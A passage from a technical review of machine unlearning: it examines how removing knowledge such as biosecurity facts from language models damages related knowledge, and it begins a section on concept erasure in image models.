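The relationship between accuracy and distance from the target differs greatly between methods. With ELM, accuracy rises smoothly with distance. Gradient difference and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model to withstand later attempts to undo the removal, cause steep losses at all distances. Representation Rerouting and PB&J, which redirect or project activations, stay close to the original model far from the target. The paper's conclusion that all eight methods cause "non-trivial" losses on distant topics therefore seems too strong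 for these two. The differences are hard to quantify because the paper gives the curves only as plots.

The methods also differ in how much of the target they remove. TAR and gradient difference suppress it most, and they also do the most damage far from it. Because the comparison doesn't hold the amount of removal fixed, a method that does little damage far from the target may be more precise, or it may have changed the model less.

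The curve may also exaggerate the distant losses because it measures each question's distance from one seed topic at a time, although the removal targeted biosecurity as a whole. An article can be close to one seed and far from another, so the average question appears at nearly eight distances. If a treated model has forgotten a virus that is rank 5 for one seed and rank 700 for another, the loss counts at both ranks. Rinberg and colleagues mention the option of keeping only the smallest distance for each topic. This would probably lower the distant end of the curves.

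How far a removal reaches also depends on when training stops. RMU's accuracy falls steadily over the eight saved stages of its training, while ELM's drops sharply at first and then partly recovers. With gradient difference, some intermediate stages do better than later ones. A developer who picks the stage with the lowest score on the target may therefore cause much wider side effects than necessary, and couldn't detect them from that score alone.

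### Too narrow and too wide at once

The treated models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the same topics or their closest neighbours, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. A model might fail a WMDP question about how anthrax makes its toxin and still answer a question drawn from the Wikipedia article on the anthrax bacterium. If the aim was to remove anthrax as a subject, the removal has missed part of it, and it can also reduce the model's accuracy on subjects that have little to do with weapons.

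Rinberg and colleagues think that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept mostly intact. They add that some neighbours are misleading because words such as "mole" have several meanings. The gap is smaller when they plot accuracy against similarity instead of rank, since rank exaggerates small differences close to the target. Memorised test questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for RMU, because its published version doesn't train on them.

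The format of the benchmark could account for part of the gap. The correct answer is B or C in about 82% of RippleBench questions. A model that had lost all its knowledge of biology and always answered C would score 44%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP. If it always answered D, it would score 8%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't affect the curves because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if the removal doesn't change how strongly the model prefers certain letters, and a method that damages the model's output may change that.

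The two sets of questions also test different kinds of knowledge. The WMDP questions cover the precursors of dangerous work, whereas an encyclopedia article on anthrax includes its history and its effects on cattle. A developer who wants to remove help for weapon-makers might be willing to leave those facts in the model. Whether the removal is too narrow depends on what it was meant to cover, which neither benchmark defines.

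Rinberg and colleagues also conclude that the shape of a ripple curve depends on the method and changes little from one model to another, based on nearly identical curves across Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. But they ran only ELM on all four models. They ran RMU on Llama3 and Zephyr, and the other six methods on Llama3 alone. Even the four models used for ELM are not all independent, because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, RMU removed much more from Zephyr than from Llama3, which suggests that at least a method's strength can vary with the model or the settings.

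### Damage at three distances

A larger set of removals shows how much a removal's reach depends on the choice of forget set. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 clusters by meaning and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each. They removed each of the 100 sets separately and tested every model on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster and on passages from the other nine clusters. They did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions, adjusted to make the tokens to be forgotten less likely.

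In all six combinations, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on the same domain and least on distant domains. The table gives the averages for gradient ascent on Llama. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions that Su and colleagues generated from the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity, multiple of original | Rise in average loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
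| Forget set | 5.20 | 1.65 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 1.34 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Distant domains | 2.42 | 0.88 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

To compare removals of different strength, Su and colleagues divide the damage on a test set by the damage on the forget set:

damage ratio = log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the test set) / log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the forget set)

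A ratio of 0 means that the removal did not damage the test set, and a ratio of 1 means that it damaged the test set as much as the target. Since perplexity is e raised to the average loss, the ratio equals the rise in loss on the test set divided by the rise on the forget set. From the averages in the table, the ratio is 1.34/1.65, or about 0.81, for the same domain, and 0.88/1.65, or about 0.54, for distant domains. These are ratios of averages, so they may differ somewhat from the average ratio over all pairs of sets. Still, the average loss on unrelated subjects rose more than half as much as the loss on the target.

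The damage looks milder when measured by accuracy, which fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same domain (about 39% of the forget-set loss) and 2.9 on distant domains (about 31%). The gap between same-domain and distant text, which looked large in perplexity, is only 0.7 points in accuracy. One reason may be that gradient ascent damages general language ability, which raises perplexity on any text even if the model can still pick the right answer to a question. The model still answered 52.1% of the forget-set questions correctly, so the removal was far from complete.

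These results are for gradient ascent, the harshest of the three methods, run without a retain term. On Qwen, it raised perplexity on the forget set nearly thirteenfold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its original value. The smaller side effects of NPO and UNDIAL are much less impressive given how little they changed the target, so a measure of collateral damage has to account for the strength of the removal.

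### Predicting the damage in advance

Under the same settings, some forget sets caused more widespread damage than others, and some domains were more vulnerable. Su and colleagues therefore tried to predict the damage ratio before unlearning. They computed 80 features from each forget set, each test set and the relation between the two, such as text length and the distance between their average embeddings. The predictor did not use gradients or treated models.

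One of the ten clusters was kept out of the predictors' training. On that cluster, the best of three kinds of predictor explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in the damage ratio, depending on the model and the unlearning method. That result is encouraging, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which predictor would do best, and the three can differ widely. For gradient ascent on Qwen, they explained 75%, 50% and 26% of the variation.

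The distance between the two sets was the most useful single feature, and damage was lower when they were further apart. In a test on Llama, a predictor that used only the relation between the two averages ranked pairs by damage with correlations of 0.35 to 0.60, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The full predictor reached 0.54 to 0.59. Elsewhere the paper reports much higher correlations, up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, and its different figures for UNDIAL on Llama are hard to reconcile. Even with the lower correlations, a developer could use the predictor to decide which forget sets to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

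Two other papers support the link between content and damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that harmless examples changed more after unlearning when they were closer to the forget set in the model's representations. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that removing one set of scientific claims also damaged a second set for some papers but not for others. The study attributes this pattern to the papers rather than the algorithms, because it was consistent across algorithms. A developer can use distance to estimate the average damage, but not to predict exactly which knowledge will be lost.

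### Knowledge holes

Averages can also hide severe failures on particular questions. Ko and colleagues define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the treated model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the forget set. They searched for holes in two ways.

For the adjacent set, a language model took keywords from the forget documents and wrote harmless questions about them. If a document explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. The questions didn't depend on how any treated model answered. After filtering, 161 questions remained for three methods that had removed 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and 105 remained for RMU, which had removed biosecurity knowledge.

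Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete reply. The table gives the share of answers that scored 1 after unlearning. None of the original models' answers on the adjacent set scored 1.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Searched questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers (LLMU) | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
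| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retain text (GAKL) | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The abstract quotes only the 98.7%, which is easy to misread. To find the questions, Ko and colleagues trained a second language model to write prompts and rewarded it when the treated model answered badly. They collected the valid prompts that earned the highest reward, which meant the answer was gibberish, and then removed unsuitable prompts and near-duplicates. Every question was therefore chosen because the treated model had already failed on it. For RMU, 75 questions were left, and 98.7% is 74 of them. The figure shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

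The 75.2% figure is a fairer estimate for harmless questions close to the forget set, although it comes from the worst of the four methods and from questions built around harmful keywords. Some of the damage depends on how the developer trains the model. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with all the weights trainable and a lower learning rate, 24% of answers on the adjacent set were very poor. The average grade fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with large differences between three runs, so a single run can be a misleading measure of the damage a method does.

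In the searched questions, the holes left by NPO and the two forms of gradient ascent included everyday subjects such as food, folklore and entertainment. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. RMU's holes were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research. Its model produced gibberish when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, a question a student might well ask. RMU's holes may have been narrower because the method is more local or because its forget set was much more specialised, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

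### What happened when the holes were repaired

One remedy is to train the model on the questions it now fails, which Ko and colleagues did with the LLMU model in two ways. Ordinary training on good answers raised the average grade on the adjacent set from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above its original level. Training the model to keep its predictions close to the original model's raised the grade to 7.2. But both repairs also brought back harmful knowledge. The share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with the first repair and to 90% with the second. A new search also found more failures on adjacent questions in each repaired model.

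They then tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and rerunning the unlearning from the original model. This kept harmful answers at zero and partly protected the added questions. On 600 searched questions, the average grade rose from 1.1 to 2.2, which is still very poor, and on 100 adjacent ones it rose from 3.4 to 6.1. They repeated the search and unlearning twice more, and each search found new questions that the model failed.

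The repairs had uneven effects on the adjacent set. The share of very poor answers fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, rose to 65.2% in the second, which was worse than before any repair, and then fell to 27.6%. A retain set can protect the examples it contains, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a few hundred examples to protect everything around the target.

### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

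MMLU scores changed by at most 2.3 points in these experiments, partly because MMLU averages over many subjects. Suppose that 2% of an exam's questions concern infectious disease and that unlearning lowers accuracy on them from 70% to 30%. The exam score falls by only 0.8 points, although the model has lost most of its measurable knowledge of the subject. A benchmark with many subjects is useful for detecting general damage, but its average is a poor way to detect a loss in one subject.

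How much damage a benchmark detects also depends on the form of the answer. In a multiple-choice exam, a model only has to score one of four options above the others, which it can often do even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph on the subject. MT-Bench, which grades written replies, detected more of the damage in Ko and colleagues' tests. After LLMU, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10. Among general benchmarks, tests of free writing are therefore likely to be more sensitive.

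A benchmark is even less informative when its questions are also the retain set. The three methods that removed harmful answers used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to protect the model's other knowledge. After unlearning, the models' TruthfulQA scores went up, but their answers to adjacent questions got much worse.

Removal can have side effects other than lost knowledge. Counterfactual methods replace the facts to be forgotten with false ones. According to *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), they also make a model invent more facts on unrelated tasks, and do so more than other kinds of unlearning for the same amount of forgetting. A test on the retained subjects may miss this, since a model can know the right answer to many questions and still be more likely to make things up.

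### When a question belongs to both sides

Most tests present forget questions and retain questions separately, but people's questions don't always fit into one group. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical and harmless, but botulinum toxin, the active substance in Botox, is also a potential weapon. It isn't clear whether a model without knowledge of bioweapons should be able to answer it.

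Hu and colleagues' benchmark, BLUR, creates overlap artificially by joining a forget question to a retain question. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of a kingdom in another fantasy series. The model should still be able to answer the second part. Hu and colleagues scored how much of the original model's answer to the retain question appeared in the treated model's reply. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.31 for the retain question alone and 0.14 when it was joined to a forget question. The score fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for biosecurity and from 0.25 to 0.09 for famous people.

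These drops probably overstate the effect. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the joined questions, and any model may answer more briefly or in different words when asked two questions at once. In one of their examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem whether the question is asked alone or joined to another, but it uses different wording, which would lower the overlap without any loss of knowledge. Part of the effect is real, because the treated model's reply to the same joined question contains nothing about the theorem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is far from perfect.

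BLUR also tests the reverse effect, by training a model on harmless text after a removal and checking whether the removed knowledge comes back. After NPO had removed biosecurity knowledge, the model's replies to forget questions had an overlap of 0.08 with the original answers. Training on general college biology raised this to 0.17, and training on text loosely related to the forget set raised it to 0.26, although neither contained the answers. Meaningless filler text raised it to 0.15, so some of the gain may come from the model writing normal sentences again rather than recovering biology knowledge.

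The clearest result comes from Hu and colleagues, who replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the biosecurity forget set. An abstract algebra question might then have a viral enzyme among its options, while the question itself and the right answer stayed the same. Gradient ascent and NPO models scored about as well as before, and some did slightly better, perhaps because unlearning had made the inserted terms less likely. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. It could evidently answer many of these questions without the inserted term, so the drop reflects disruption by that term rather than lost knowledge of algebra.

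## Why a removal damages related knowledge

Removing a concept usually does the most damage to knowledge close to it in meaning, but that closeness doesn't explain how the damage happens. Four kinds of link between the removed concept and other knowledge can cause it, and they need different remedies.

The network may use the same representations and processing for the removed subject and a related one, so switching off a shared feature, such as one for infection, would harm knowledge of both.

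Two subjects may also have gradients that point the same way, so a change to the weights that makes the model worse at one makes it worse at the other.

Subjects with little in common may occur together in the training text. Marburg virus is named after a German town, so articles about the virus often mention the town. Removing a model's knowledge of the virus could therefore also damage its knowledge of the town.

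Lastly, a model may be able to work out a removed fact from other facts it still knows. If a developer wants to prevent this, they must also remove some of those other facts. Even a perfect method would cause this loss, because the developer's goal requires it.

Related subjects often have several of these links, so researchers can't tell which link is responsible by comparing only distance with damage.

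### Gradients that point the same way

Let L_f be the loss on the forget set and L_r the loss on a neighbouring text that the developer wants to keep. Their gradients at the current weights θ are g_f and g_r, and each points in the direction that raises its loss fastest. One step of gradient ascent moves the weights to

θ′ = θ + ηg_f

where η is the step size. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it gives

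change in L_f ≈ η g_f·g_f = η‖g_f‖²

change in L_r ≈ η g_f·g_r = η‖g_f‖‖g_r‖ × (cosine of the angle between them)

Suppose both gradients have length 2, η is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.5. The target's loss rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and the neighbour's by half as much, 0.2. If the gradients were at right angles, the neighbour's loss would stay the same, and with a cosine of −0.5 it would fall by 0.2.

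The damage also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the neighbour's gradient had length 4, the neighbour's loss would rise by 0.4, as much as the target's. Differences in length may help explain why some forget sets do more harm than others. In one of Su and colleagues' settings, the most damaging of 100 forget sets had 2.15 times the impact of the least damaging.

A retain term doesn't remove the conflict. If the developer gives the two losses equal weight, the step becomes η(g_f − g_r). In the example, the neighbour's loss falls by 0.2, but the target's rises by 0.2 instead of 0.4, because training on the neighbour also restores some of the target. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when retain texts on biology brought back some of the knowledge they were removing. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), the same dot product determines the least retained performance a method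 must lose for a given amount of forgetting.

The approximation holds for one small step. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the same formula and presents it as a way to predict the direction and relative size of the effects, but not the full course of training. Both gradients change as the weights change, so the angle between them at the start may be of little use for predicting the effect of the fiftieth step.

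The formula also assumes that the neighbour's loss changes linearly along the step. If the loss curves upward with curvature k, the damage increases by about ½k(η‖g_f‖)². The step in the example has length 0.2, so a curvature of 10 would add 0.2 and double the damage. Curvature matters most for texts that the model already predicts well, because their gradients may be close to zero. The formula then predicts almost no damage at any angle, although a large enough step could still ruin the predictions.

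The actual step often differs from ηg_f, because common training algorithms such as AdamW rescale the change in each weight separately, and RMU follows the gradient of a different loss. The calculation still works for any small step, but it must use the dot product of g_r with the actual step.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) directly measures the similarity between gradients on forget and retain examples in image classifiers. It compares the classifiers before and after grokking, a late stage of training in which a model that had only fitted its training examples begins to generalise. Before grokking, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.990 in one classifier and 0.999 in another. If the gradients were also equal in length, a small unlearning step would hurt the retain examples almost as much as the forget examples. After grokking, the cosines were lower and the unlearning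 was cleaner, but the models had also changed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the lower cosines caused the improvement.

### Shared representations

A simple linear model predicts w·x from a list of features x. Its gradient for one example is the prediction error multiplied by x, so examples with similar features tend to have gradients along the same line. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that when gradient ascent removes one example from such a model, the damage to another depends on how closely their features align. The paper counts only damage that retraining without the forget set would have avoided.

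Even in this model, the two causes do not always occur together. If two examples have identical features but the model's prediction is too high for one and too low for the other, their gradients point in opposite directions, so raising the loss on one lowers it on the other.

*What Should LLMs Forget* found that unlearning in language models does more damage to harmless examples whose representations are closer to the forget set, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. But both papers studied existing models, in which subjects with similar representations probably also share vocabulary and training texts. A stronger test of whether similar representations cause the damage would change how much two subjects share inside the model while keeping the texts and the unlearning method the same.

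Wybitul and colleagues did this in September 2026. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, using the same topic labels as Shilov and colleagues. They varied entanglement with SGTM, which trains a small region of the network to specialise in biology. The six models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, and any earlier steps were ordinary training. Spreading the SGTM steps throughout training would have separated biology even at a low percentage, because of routing absorption. They did not delete the region afterwards, because they were using SGTM only to vary entanglement.

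They checked that the models differed as intended by averaging each text's final-layer activations and measuring how far biology texts lay from other texts, using three measures of distance. By all three measures, biology texts moved farther from the rest as the share of SGTM steps grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, dividing the models into three that were more entangled and three that were less. As a control, they measured the distance between general topics and the adjacent topics of medicine, chemistry and environment. That distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

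They then removed biology from every model with weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization and RMU. For each method, they tried four to six settings and ran each setting five times. To compare the models fairly, they measured how much the loss on retained text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the less entangled models with the one trained without SGTM.

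| Method | Rise in loss on retained text | Rise in loss on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower on average, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the six models fall into the same two groups as before. For weight divergence regularization, the difference is so small that it could be noise. RMU damaged retained text so little that its fourfold difference is between very small numbers, and the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the less entangled group.

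The adjacent topics matter more to a developer who wants to remove biology and keep medicine. None of the methods trained on adjacent texts, so nothing directly protected knowledge of these topics. Less entanglement still reduced the damage under weighted gradient ascent. Under RMU, the models' results largely overlapped, and Wybitul and colleagues think the losses were too small to reveal any order among the models.

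Wybitul and colleagues note that they could not change entanglement alone. SGTM changes the whole course of training and may have changed other properties of the models, most obviously localization, since SGTM is meant to store a subject in a small region. The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge, because strict masking leaves even the full model weak at the subject. They measured each model against its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same loss of knowledge in a model that knew less to begin with. They also did only one training run for each share of SGTM steps.

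The experiment used the same texts and unlearning methods for all six models, so unlike earlier studies, it can still rule out differences in either as an explanation. It is good evidence that the way a model organises a subject affects how cleanly a developer can remove that subject. Training also changed how entangled biology was, which suggests that entanglement doesn't depend only on the subject.

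### Subjects that occur in the same text

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the effect of co-occurrence by teaching models the same facts in texts organized differently. Their main dataset has 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as their fathers and birthplaces. In one version, each training text was a short biography that wove together all the facts about one person. In another, the biography listed the facts in separate sentences. In a third, each fact had its own short texts.

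After training, the researchers tried to remove about 100 facts with gradient ascent or a task vector and measured how selective the removal was. On their score, 0.5 means the target facts and the other facts disappear at the same rate, and 1 means the removal is perfectly selective. The averages below cover three models, the two methods and two kinds of forget set.

| Training texts | Target of the removal | Average score |
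|---|---|---|
| Woven biographies | 100 scattered facts | 0.50 |
| Woven biographies | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 |
| Biographies in separate sentences | 100 scattered facts | 0.61 |
| Separate texts for each fact | 100 scattered facts | 0.64 |

When the model learned the facts from woven biographies, removing the target facts was no better than forgetting at random. Removal was more selective when the sentences were separated, even though the people, the facts and their logical relations stayed the same. Other facts in the forget set can't explain the difference, because the forget texts used for these averages stated only the target facts. Learning the facts in one passage must have linked them in the model.

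Removing everything about a person also worked better than removing scattered facts. This is encouraging for developers who want to remove a whole subject, provided that the training texts on that subject cover little else. Virology texts often cover other subjects too, since a single article may describe a virus, the patients it infects and the town where doctors first saw it.

The models learned these facts in a final round of training, from only three versions of each text. In web training data, a well-known fact appears in thousands of texts with different surroundings, which may weaken its tie to any one context. Facts that appear in only a few texts are probably more like those in the experiment. Neither method had a retain term, which might have protected some of the other facts.

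### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model knows facts A and B, and C follows from them. If a developer removes only C, the model can work it out again from A and B. Removing A or B as well would prevent this, but the model would lose a fact the developer wanted to keep. Weakening the model's ability to combine facts would also prevent it, but would make the model worse at nearly everything.

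The remaining option is to keep A, B and the general ability, and train the model not to make this one inference. The model would then have to learn an exception to a rule that works everywhere else. Networks tend to learn simple rules, so the exception may fail when the question is reworded, or it may spread to inferences the developer wanted to keep.

This problem would exist even if every fact had its own removable part of the network. Cutting out the part that holds C would leave A and B untouched, and the model could still derive C from them.

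Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make a similar argument about abilities: a piece of knowledge may be fairly local, but a capability combines many pieces, often from different fields. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. Removing the knowledge could also backfire, because a model without it may fail to avoid security flaws. Barez and colleagues therefore consider unlearning more promising for removing specific data to protect privacy than for controlling dangerous abilities. They describe the rebuilding of abilities as a risk but report no experiment that shows it.

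The inference can also be probabilistic. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that no longer contains the fact of who runs a company but still contains the facts that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts alone proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely. There may be a lot of such evidence, and a developer would have to decide how strong the remaining evidence can be.

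*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a removed fact can still be inferred from what the model knows. It calls the removal deep if the remaining facts don't imply the removed one under a given set of inference rules. For instance, deep removal of the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt also requires removing either the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier or the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier, because together they imply it. The model must also lose at least one fact from every other set that implies it.

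The dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules such as "a husband's child is the wife's child". For each target fact, the researchers looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal would make the target impossible to deduce from what remained. Recall is the share of facts the method removed from the minimal set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

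One study removed 55 facts, one at a time, from four models with four methods. Gradient ascent could delete the target fact itself with little damage to other knowledge. But no method could delete at least 80% of the facts it needed to delete (recall) while keeping at least 80% of the others (accuracy). Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall reached 80%. At that point, in both Llama models, it kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The removal therefore missed some facts it needed to delete and deleted many others of the same kind.

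This test checks whether the model still contains the facts that imply the target, but not whether it can infer the target from them. Even if the model can't, a person who extracted those facts could.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to reduce the damage from deep removal. They map the chains of facts from which a model could infer a target, then look for a set of facts whose removal would break every chain. Among such sets, they look for the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

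Suppose a model could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings through either their father, Arthur, or their mother, Molly. Its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. If removing a fact counts as a loss equal to the model's confidence in it, removing all four gives a loss of 3.0. Removing only the weaker fact about each parent blocks both inferences with a loss of 1.3, and graph theory calls this choice a minimum cut.

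The test used 100 Harry Potter facts in two large models. The chain score in the table is 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if all are broken. The next column gives the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same, and the last gives accuracy on a reasoning test. All results are for gradient ascent.

| Model | Facts to remove | Chain score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
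|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

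Removing all the supporting facts destroyed Gemma's ability to answer nearby questions or pass the reasoning test, although its MMLU score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. Its perfect chain score therefore means little, because a chain counts as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many chains usable.

On Qwen, removing only the targets broke most of the chains of supporting facts. Some targets may have been supporting facts for other targets, and gradient ascent probably also damaged supporting facts it wasn't aimed at. When Wang and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters on Qwen, removing the targets alone barely weakened the chains or even strengthened them. Collateral damage can therefore make a removal look deeper than it was designed to be.

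The minimum cut reduces how much knowledge the model loses when a derivable fact is removed, but it still loses some. In the Weasley example, it would lose one fact about Ginny's father and another about a mother and child. The method also has to find the chains first, and it became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average chain score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

The derivability argument matters more for some requests than for others. If the aim is to undo the influence of certain documents, the removal can succeed even if the model can still work out C from A and B, since a model retrained without those documents could do the same. The argument is also weak for a rare fact or a self-contained group of facts that little else implies. And a model may fail to combine facts that it has, especially over many steps. But such failures will probably become less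 common as models get better at reasoning, so a removal that is good enough for one model may not be for its successor.

### How the same links leave knowledge behind

Entanglement may also help a fact survive a removal. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with facts about Harry Potter and US senators. Unlike Wybitul and colleagues, who measured shared representations, they measured co-occurrence. For each subject, they built a network of names, linking those that appeared together in the source texts. A prompt gets a higher entanglement score if it mentions more names and if those names are closer to the most prominent ones.

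Shah and colleagues used 1,200 prompts per subject and four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion weights. Before any removal, the models recalled more facts when the prompts had higher scores, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's method, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a retain term, it was negative for every model and both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25. They conclude that the first method leaves the routes to a fact in place, while gradient ascent does the most damage where facts share weights.

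To test whether entanglement was the cause, researchers rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question. After removal with Eldan and Russinovich's method, raising the score increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69, and lowering it reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12. After removal with gradient ascent, raising the score reduced recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering it increased recall from 0.37 to 0.62.

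These are large changes, but the rewriting changed only the prompts, not the links between facts inside the model. Some edits that raised the score, such as replacing a pronoun with a name, also gave the model a clue. The gradient ascent results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Before the rewriting, recall was higher for the high-scoring prompts (0.37) than for the low-scoring ones (0.13), although the reported correlation is negative. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average score, and after gradient ascent they improved recall in all eight combinations of subject and model. The evidence that well-connected facts can survive a removal is therefore stronger than the evidence that gradient ascent reverses the pattern.

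A small example shows how shared features can cause both leftover knowledge and damage. Suppose the model recalls a fact when the fact's active features add up to more than 1.5, and each feature contributes 1. The target fact has three features. Each of three neighbouring facts uses one of those features and one of its own.

| Shared features removed | Total for the target | Target recalled? | Neighbours lost |
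|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 2 |

After the developer removes one shared feature, the model still recalls the target but has lost one of its neighbours. Removing a second feature deletes the target and another neighbour. If the target shared none of its three features, the developer could remove them all without losing any neighbours.

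## Removing concepts from image models

Removing a concept from an image model is called concept erasure. Researchers have tested it mostly on Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models with public weights. It is easier to see how far a removal extends in an image model than in a language model. If cars have been removed from an image model, anyone can check whether it still draws buses by asking for one, whereas researchers need thousands of questions to find out what a language model has lost along with biology.

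### How a prompt shapes a picture

During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a diffusion model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and the network's cross-attention layers use them to work out what belongs in each part of the picture. At each step, the model usually predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

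prediction = e(empty) + s · [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

Here e is the predicted noise and s is a number above 1. The part in brackets is what the prompt adds.

### Steering away from the prompt

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and three co-authors turned this difference around. Their method, known as ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose predictions are e₀. It trains the model to respond to the unwanted prompt with

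target = e₀(empty) − η · [e₀(prompt) − e₀(empty)]

where η sets the strength. Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the original model predicts 2 with an empty prompt and 5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The prompt adds 3. With η = 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1, so the name now pushes the picture as far away from Van Gogh as it used to push it towards him. ELM, the later method for language models, does much the same to the logarithms of token probabilities.

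ESD needs only the concept's name, because the model can generate its own training pictures. A word or phrase therefore sets the data boundary, whereas the language-model methods mostly used a set of documents. This is convenient, but people can ask for the same picture in many ways.

### Vehicles without "vehicle"

Earlier evaluations typically used a small set of prompts for each target, according to the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024). In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) wrote 64 prompts for each of 79 everyday objects, 5,056 in total. They varied the prompts by adding sizes, colours and materials, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and sorted the objects into 11 broader categories. They tested six erasure methods, including ESD, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating four pictures per prompt. They checked what each picture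 showed with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and three models that answer questions about pictures.

In one experiment, researchers erased a broad category from an image model and then prompted the model for images of its members. The table gives the share of those images that CLIP still assigned to the erased category.

| Erased category | Original model | Range over the six methods |
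|---|---|---|
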